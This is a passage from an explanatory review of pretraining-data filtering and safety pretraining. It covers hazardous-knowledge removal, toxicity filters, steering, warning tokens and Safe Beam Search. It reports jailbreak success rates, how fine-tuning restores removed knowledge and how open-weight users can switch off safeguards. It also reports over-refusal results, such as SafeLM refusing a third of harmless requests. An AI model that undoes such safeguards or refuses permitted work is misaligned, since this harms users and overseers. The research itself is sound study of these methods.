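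Standard tests could easily miss this kind of loss. Losing the oil article doesn't matter, because thousands of others contain the same information, but losing the hepatitis study might, because few documents contain its findings and general tests are unlikely to cover them. A doctor who uses the model could notice a gap that average test scores don't reflect.

More accurate classifiers would remove fewer harmless documents, such as the one about the basketball tournament, but developers would still have to decide what to do with dual-use research. A paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible, for example, could help people design vaccines or start an epidemic. *Deep Ignorance* avoids the problem by treating whatever WMDP-Bio tests as the knowledge to remove. Developers have no such ready-made boundary, so they have to decide how much legitimate biology to give up for each reduction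 in risk.

### Removing words instead of documents

Some of the waste comes from deleting whole documents. If a history of a port city has one paragraph about treating cholera, a document filter must either delete the whole history or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep it out of their models without losing biology.

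A document classifier labelled 18% of the documents in the training data as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Filtering whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still misses medical phrases scattered through the rest.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

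Running this tool on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to distinguish computer viruses from biological ones.

There are two ways to use the labels, masking and removal. In the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", the words "insert the catheter" might be labelled as medical. With masking, the model still reads those words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model has to predict "before lunch" without knowing what the nurse will do.

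Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in learning. Let C_f be the computation spent on training a filtered model. Let C_b be the computation that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Then

slowdown = C_f / C_b

After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

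The 7,000 figure is probably less exact than it looks. The training runs differed in computation by a factor of about 100, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line to unfiltered models much smaller than any in the experiment.

Other tests support the general finding. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no measurable effect in other subjects. On common health searches, the token-filtered models' answers were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

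Some of these answers were fluent but nonsensical. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token removal gave "regular lung cleaning" as a way to prevent lung cancer. A developer who removed a subject that the public asks about would need to train the model to respond that it doesn't know, because confident answers like these could hurt people.

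Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. They compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest model size, reversing token removal took 13 times as much text as reversing the unlearning. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over circuit breaking. Medical knowledge may be harder to remove by filtering whole documents, since most documents mention medicine somewhere.

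Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. A developer can't get the same protection by filtering only the midtraining data, even though that would take much less compute to test.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels, and it became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few errors to the classifier's labels. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove more, but the model then loses more harmless text and needs more training to make up for it.

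### Refusing without understanding

If a model needs to understand a danger to refuse requests about it, filtering could make refusal training harder. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of health questions and ordinary requests, training it to refuse every health question in one sentence and answer the rest normally. They tested each model on new questions of both kinds, and another language model judged which replies were refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random settings.

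The results depended on how they had filtered the data:

- After token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- After masking, it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary requests.
- After document filtering, it largely failed to learn the distinction, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

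Models that lacked the hazardous knowledge could still refuse, but only those trained with token removal refused better than the unfiltered model. Document filtering, the most common method, did worst. It did better in a second version of the experiment, where the models only had to produce a single refusal signal instead of a sentence.

Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model learning to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, medical terms are almost entirely new to the model, so it can easily use them as a cue to refuse. This would also explain why masking gave no such benefit, since a model trained with masking has still processed the terms many times as context.

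A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see which distinctions the models could draw. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model. In a comparison using small models, however, the token-filtered ones were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

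This crude kind of refusal might be acceptable for a narrow field such as methods of making a pathogen more dangerous, where a developer may be content for the model to refuse every request. It would work badly in medicine, where the same model should explain a drug's safe dose to a carer and refuse to help a poisoner. Telling these requests apart requires some knowledge of what the drug does.

The questions in the experiment were also undisguised. A request that avoided technical vocabulary would contain few unfamiliar words to trigger a refusal. This may not matter much for specialised science, because a model that lacked the facts would have little to reveal. It matters more for harms that need no special knowledge, such as abuse or fraud, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works differently for these.

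### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

All these filters miss some hazardous text. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain, making filtering less effective at some model size larger than those tested so far. They add that a model would have to reason at length to work out an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring systems more chance to notice.

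In *Beyond data filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative that keeps hazardous text in the training data but reserves some of the model's parameters for it. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the algorithm directs the updates to those parameters. The developer deletes them after training, which ideally removes the hazardous knowledge.

The method's main attraction is that it may tolerate labelling mistakes. If a hazardous document has no label, the model may still use the reserved parameters to predict it, because they already hold related knowledge. Much of what the model learns from the document would then be stored in those parameters, which the developer later deletes. Rathi and Radford consider this a promising research direction, along with selecting data by its measured influence on a model's abilities.

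A developer could also release the reduced model to the public and keep the complete one for vetted researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar approach for ordinary filtering, in which the developer trains the filtered model further on the dual-use material to make a restricted version. They expect this training to be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Both can be true only if the developer has data or computing power that the attacker lacks.

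### What developers disclose

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements for the revised *Deep Ignorance* and found none that precisely described what the company had removed, how it had removed it, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result. Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether a company used a filter like the ones described here or a short list of banned websites.

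The Chinese company Moonshot AI has been somewhat more open about a recent model. In October 2026 it said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company describes Kimi as its most capable open-weight model, in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish the parameters by 4 November. A model of that size is more than 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

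According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. The company aimed to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without making it worse at programming. On the company's own test, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

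The filtered model therefore failed twice as many of the tasks, but it still succeeded at about four out of five and outperformed its predecessor. Filtering had a much smaller effect here than in the biology experiments, where the filtered models did no better than guessing on the strictest test. One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep those skills. A model that can find and fix a bug has much of what it needs to exploit one, whereas knowing school biology isn't enough to work out the results of specialised virology experiments.

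Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cybersecurity. This aim is more modest than removing a model's knowledge of hacking, and the scores are consistent with it. The scores do not measure how much of the lost ability an outsider could restore by fine-tuning, which matters at least as much for an open-weight model as its scores at release.

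## Filtering out toxic text, and whether models still learn to avoid it

Writing abuse takes even less specialist knowledge than hacking, so a fluent model can still do it even if developers remove cruel text from its training data. Developers have filtered out toxic text for years anyway, mainly because base models imitate the text they are trained on.

"Toxic" in this research usually means text that an automated classifier rates as probably profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. Many researchers use Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on people's ratings of online comments, so its scores reflect the values of the people who rated them. It also sometimes flags harmless text.

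### The trade-off in base models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages from Common Crawl. Before training each model, they deleted every document that Perspective API scored above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39% of the text.

They then gave each base model the start of a passage and sampled 25 continuations. When the start was harmless, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the most strictly filtered model. Toxic output fell by an average of 52.1% across three tests of this kind.

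The same filter made the model worse at detecting toxic text. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model for this task, and the most strictly filtered one scored 5.2% lower than the unfiltered one. On the last round of DynaHate, a dataset written to fool hate-speech detectors, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. But it fell by less than a point on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

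The true loss of detection ability may be larger, because fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxicity probably restores some of it. The filter also left less text to learn from, and scores on unrelated questions fell by 2.7%. But having less text probably doesn't explain the weaker detection, since a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 raised detection scores by 1.8%. Deleting the least toxic 8% of the text also raised detection scores, by 1.4%, but toxic output rose by 15.6%.

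A moderate filter gives up much less. With a threshold of 0.5, toxic output still fell by 35%, and detection by only 1.8%.

Later work on very small models controlled better for the amount of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing all the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced social bias in the models and slightly lowered their general performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less.

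Toxicity filters can also remove personal data, but not reliably. In the Pile, another large training collection, Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as others to contain personal details such as names and email addresses. They found no such pattern in C4.

### Whose text disappears

2021 audits by Dodge, Xu and Welbl, each with colleagues, found that efforts to remove toxicity disproportionately affected text by and about minorities. Filtering by a list of forbidden words, for example, can remove a gay man's account of being insulted as well as the insult itself.

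Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web pages. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, found mentions of people who appear in Wikipedia, and counted how many of those mentions each filter would remove.

The five filters aimed at harmful text tended to remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The word list that C4's creators used removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective API removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a negligible difference.

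Part of the gap arises because the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, and a developer may be content to lose those pages. Other losses are harder to defend. The most frequent matches for a second word list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", and a filter that deletes every sentence containing "slave" deletes a good deal of writing about history. Developers also can't assume that filters are interchangeable. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another, widely used classifier flagged.

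These counts cover text about well-known people, so they don't measure how much text written by minorities is lost. A model trained on less text about a group may also be worse at recognising abuse aimed at that group, but Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so they couldn't test this.

They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had largely lost interest in filtering for harm and turned to post-training instead. This shift makes Longpre and colleagues' results harder to apply, because they measured toxic output in base models and most people now use models with a lot of further training.

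### Why toxic text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct afterwards. Their argument starts from how models store concepts. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so activity further along the "toxic" direction goes with more toxic text. Because a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If "toxic" overlaps with "informal", pushing the model away from toxicity will also make its writing stiff.

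Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. For concept i, whose direction v_i has length 1, they define it as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. E_i is therefore 0 if concept i is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 10° and 95°. The first two each have an entanglement of cos 10°, or 0.98. The third is 85° from both of their lines and has an entanglement of 0.09, so a researcher could adjust it with little effect on the others.

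A mathematical result called the Welch bound limits how well N concepts can avoid each other in M dimensions, when N is larger than M. The most entangled of them must have

E ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The researchers first experimented on tiny models with a four-dimensional internal state, which had to learn 12 features from three repeating patterns of symbols. With N = 12 and M = 4, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. (Twelve lines can't be spaced evenly enough in four dimensions to reach it, so the true minimum is slightly higher.) The models' average entanglement was about 0.8, well above the bound. The bound shows that some overlap is unavoidable, but it doesn't predict how much.

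When one pattern made up only a small share of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as its share grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will store toxicity in a direction shared with more common concepts.

### The 4chan experiment

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They treated C4 as clean text and kept its amount fixed, while increasing the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

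The models trained on 4chan data represented toxicity slightly better. The team trained simple classifiers to separate toxic from harmless statements using the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are small components of the network. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. The toxic-data model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which mattered more for what followed.

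They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which pushes the activity of the 30 most informative heads in the non-toxic direction while the model is writing. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, as well as fine-tuning on example conversations and a prompt that asked for respectful answers.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the clean model and the second is for the model with 10% toxic data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means less fluency.

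| Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
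| Fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the toxic data made the model more toxic, as Longpre and colleagues' results would suggest. But after any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the clean model, with almost no loss of fluency.

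The DPO result probably matters most in practice, because developers commonly use preference training. DPO hardly changed the clean model, but it reduced the other model's ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 27.45. Fine-tuning on conversations left the two models less than two points apart on the same test, so the benefit depends on the kind of post-training.

### Weaknesses in the result

Under steering, the advantage of the model trained with toxic data is less consistent when the two models are compared at similar fluency. The clean model with strong steering and the toxic-data model with medium steering have almost the same loss, 2.88 and 2.85. At these settings, the toxic-data model is much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.19 against 19.82. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, it is slightly more toxic, at 14.28 against 13.33. With DPO,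 its advantage is large on both tests.

Strong steering also makes the model worse at predicting the next token. Its loss rises from 2.60 to 3.23, which is like going from a choice among about 13 equally likely options to a choice among about 25.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker still. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for text which, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. They tried it on 200 requests. With strong steering, the attack success rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model with 10% toxic data. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

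√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 7.5 percentage points is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The gap also comes from the setting that damages fluency most, where some attacks may fail only because the model no longer writes coherent answers.

Adding toxic text to the data helps only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity fell until 4chan posts made up 10% of the data and then rose, although it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the 10% and 15% models did about equally well, and the 20% model did worse. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ between models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

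4chan is also an unusual sample of toxic text. Its posts share a format and slang, so a model might learn "sounds like 4chan" as a single concept that is easy to steer away from. Abuse scattered across ordinary websites might not have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether large models need the extra examples. Li and colleagues' models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. If filters missed toxic text amounting to just 0.1% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, Beam would have trained on about 24 billion tokens of it. That might be enough if the amount of toxic text matters more than its share of the training data.

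Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean data.

### Unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a controlled test of filtering on image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. They trained the same model on sets of about eight million images, of which an automated classifier judged 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% unsafe for showing things like violence, nudity or hate. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe ones. Afterwards, the team fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers all judged safe.

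| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without measurably harming picture quality, but it made no difference with ordinary prompts, which produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time whatever the training data. The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a set of eight million and 26.2% in a set of one million.

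But even the model trained on no flagged images produced an unsafe picture about one time in six, possibly because the classifier had missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model only on images that all four classifiers labelled safe, and its rate was still 13.6%. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because when they repeated the original training without flagged images from different random starting points, the average rate varied from 14.5% to 19.3%.

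Other AI models had generated the training images, so the team also tried real photographs, filtered in the same way. The rate rose to 23.1%. The largest reduction, to 9.6%, came from replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to disregard unsafe meanings.

The harmful output that remains most likely comes from the model combining harmless things in harmful ways. If it can draw a person, a kitchen knife and a pool of red liquid, it can draw a stabbing. No filter can prevent this without also removing images of people and knives.

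Fine-tuning on safe pictures made every model less safe. Among the models trained on about eight million images, the one with the cleanest data had the largest increase in its rate of unsafe output, 8.7 percentage points. It remained the safest, but its lead over the model trained on data with 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which would raise the measured rate regardless of what the fine-tuning pictures showed.

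These findings are compatible with the 4chan experiment, where the untreated model also got worse as the share of toxic data rose to 20%. Friedrich and colleagues did not train their models to avoid unsafe pictures, so they could not tell whether such training works better on a model already trained on some. But their results show that deleting unsafe examples can leave much of the unsafe behaviour in place.

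The effect also varied with the type of harm. Nudity and sexual content closely tracked the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. This may be because a model needs examples of naked bodies to draw them accurately, but can draw a humiliating scene by arranging ordinary people in a cruel way.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why filtering worked so well for biology when it seemed to work badly for toxicity. They suggest that the result depends on what the developer wants to remove. Precise knowledge, such as a finding in virology, comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. A propensity, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. They accept that a model may need to learn something about bad behaviour of this kind to avoid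 it.

If they are right, filtering out specialised facts should leave a gap in a model's knowledge that remains after fine-tuning. Filtering out abusive text should make a base model less abusive, but a few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning should still be able to bring the behaviour back. Preference training should also work better on a model pretrained on some abusive text.

The biology and medical filtering experiments fit the first prediction, and the DPO result fits the last. To check the second prediction, O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the bad behaviour. The contrast between nudity and hate in the image generators also fits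 the idea, although nobody designed that experiment to test it.

Other evidence suggests that filtering can change propensities quite a lot. Longpre and colleagues halved toxic output with a filter. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The method made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO did. These results are compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' idea, because a model can behave better by default and still revert to toxic output under attack. But they mean it is too strong to say that filtering doesn't work for propensities, and a developer whose users are mostly well-meaning may care more about default behaviour than about behaviour under attack.

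Recent research agendas differ on this point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows O'Brien and colleagues in distinguishing scientific knowledge, which it may be possible to keep out of models robustly, from "simpler tendencies such as toxicity". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities. It cites experiments by Tice and colleagues on misaligned behaviour, which are probably the most serious challenge to a strict division between knowledge and tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says only that choices about training data could shape a model's propensities.

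In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for "narrower behaviours". This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' account, in which filtering works for precise knowledge. The two are compatible if "broad" describes a whole subject, such as dangerous virology, that still takes up only a small part of the web.

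How widely the material is spread may matter more than whether it counts as knowledge or behaviour. That would explain why Rathi and Radford's document filter was so easy to reverse for medicine, which is knowledge but turns up almost everywhere. A clearer test would be to filter out a behaviour that only a few documents teach, such as a type of fraud little known outside the trade.

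## Rewriting, labelling and adding text instead of deleting it

Instead of deleting a harmful page, a developer can have a model rewrite it to explain the harm, label it with a warning, or leave it unchanged and add other text that shows better behaviour. All three methods keep some exposure to harmful material, and in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment such exposure seemed to make models easier to correct.

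Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all of these methods in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text.

### Scoring and rewriting

The team first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model with 7 billion parameters followed a written rubric, and a smaller classifier gave a second score based on examples that an OpenAI model had labelled. The team used the higher score because it preferred overestimating harm to missing it.

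| Score | Examples from the rubric | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No swearing, adult themes, violence or illegal activity | Kept as it was |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer, a brief mention of politics or religion | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, a brief mention of self-harm or crime | Rewritten |
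| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could cause harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for illegal acts, someone's private details | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, took the pages that scored 1 to 3 and rewrote them for middle-school pupils. The instructions varied at random, so one page might become a podcast script and another a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. The model had to keep the original ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to quote on its own. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.

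One of the published examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of the Black victims and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings are a very painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism.

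Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful drawn from the page, and an assistant politely refuses, explains why, and may suggest an alternative. They then used Llama to turn these conversations into articles about ethics, written like pages from an educational website. They call these articles moral education.

### Warnings in the text

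*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, an online reading list, traces research on labelling text during pretraining to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Korbak and colleagues published in February 2023. In their method, conditional pretraining, a label shows how well a passage fits people's preferences, and the model learns which text goes with which label. A developer can later supply the "good" label to get text that fits those preferences better. According to Maini and colleagues, models of about 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned to be less toxic.

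Maini and colleagues labelled only the harmful text, inserting a special warning token at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in each harmful passage. The model learned to predict the warning like any other token. If it gives the warning a high probability while writing an answer, the answer is probably turning harmful.

Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, makes use of this. (Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.) An ordinary beam search keeps several possible continuations, extends each by one token in various ways, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version first calculates a risk for each extended continuation y:

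r(y) = P(the next token is the warning | y)

It discards the half of the continuations with the highest r, keeps the most probable of the rest, and repeats this for the next token.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car, and the search keeps only one continuation at a time. The probabilities are invented, and short phrases stand in for single tokens.

| Continuation | Probability | Probability that the warning comes next |
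|---|---|---|
| Slide a wire | 40% | 9% |
| Smash the window | 25% | 12% |
| Call a locksmith | 20% | 1% |
| Find a spare key | 15% | 2% |

An ordinary search would choose the wire. The safe version drops the wire and the smashed window, then chooses the locksmith because it is the more probable of the remaining two. Because the safe version always drops exactly half of the continuations, it discards good answers to harmless requests and keeps some harmful ones when every continuation is harmful. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also switch the safe version off, as with the steering in Li and colleagues' experiment.

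### Results after mathematics training

All the models had the same kind of post-training, including refusal examples, and afterwards they rarely answered harmful requests. To find out whether this would last, the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again. The attack success rates then differed widely.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
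|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warnings and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly less safe than training on everything, while each addition made it safer. General ability hardly changed. The team reported average scores across nine standard tests for four of these mixtures, including the unfiltered text and the safest pages alone, and all four were between 42.7% and 43.5%. The warnings worked much better when present from pretraining onwards. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

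Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe pages failed to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changed several other things.

Keeping only pages that score 0 removes far more than serious harm, including newspaper articles that mention an election and forum posts suggesting what to do about a sore knee. The scorer also often rated harmless pages too high. A smaller model that the team tried and rejected gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity". The comparison does not include a model trained on pages scoring 0 to 2, which would have excluded the serious harm but kept ordinary advice and argument.

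The refusal conversations directly train the behaviour that the test measures, so they might help even if the model learned nothing about harm. The rewritten pages are better evidence that exposure to sensitive subjects helps, because they mention those subjects without practising refusals, and adding them cut the attack success rate by ten points. But they also contain a lot of explicit moral judgment. A useful control would have added the same amount of synthetic text about harmless subjects.

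The last row combines more changes than any other. That model had warnings in its pretraining data and in some post-training examples, and it used a different decoding method, so the fall from 20% to 8% cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase on a test of 300 harmless requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM, the finished model from the project, refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3%, but attacks on it succeeded more often.

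Maini and colleagues' results also come only from models with 1.7 billion parameters. As with the 4chan experiment, much larger models may not need the extra examples of harm.

### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same team, varied when the added text first appeared. The team trained models, again with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. Some models saw rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens before the additions began, and the "100%" models never saw the additions. The team ran the experiment with and without warnings.

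The best starting point depended on the decoding method. In this table, ordinary decoding means sampling each next token from the model's ten most likely options, in proportion to their probabilities.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
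| Automated jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Safe-only training produced the least safe base models under ordinary decoding. This agrees with the earlier result, this time with no mathematics training to complicate it. But it does not independently confirm that result, because both used the same pages and safety scores.

The safe-only model also did worse on a trivia test, answering 6.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the additions from the start. Its average across seven tests was only about one point lower, so a reader who saw only the average would miss most of this difference.

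Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts before it is trained on safety material. However, Safe Beam Search relies on a strong association between harmful text and the warning, which takes training to build. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text more easily using the internal activity of models trained with the warnings from the start.

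But a later start also means less added text. Starting at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens of the new mixture, and starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more of the added text did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter apart from quantity. But the same pattern could appear if timing didn't matter and there were an ideal amount of added text, as there seemed to be with the 4chan posts.

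Minder and colleagues separated the two more carefully by giving models the same additions at different times. They kept the harmful pages and inserted short notes into them and into an equal amount of harmless text. In each note, an imagined assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written statement of the values the developer wants the model to have. The notes averaged 53 tokens and increased the training text by only 0.55%. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the notes throughout pretraining and another on the same notes only in midtraining.

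The early notes affected the model's apparent values more than the late ones did. On two-option moral dilemmas about how an AI should behave, the model with early notes chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late notes. In smaller models, the gap was about 4 points. Late notes worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, so the best time to add text may depend on which failure a developer wants to prevent.

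Minder and colleagues also tested exposure to harm more directly, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the notes but stopped training the model to predict the harmful pages around them. The model's score on questions about the constitution fell nearly to that of a model trained without notes. Replacing the notes with plain summaries had a similar effect, so extra synthetic text was not enough by itself. These results support the idea that a model learns more from a judgment about harm when it also learns the harmful text, although resistance to jailbreaks depended less on learning that text.

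### Stories about AI

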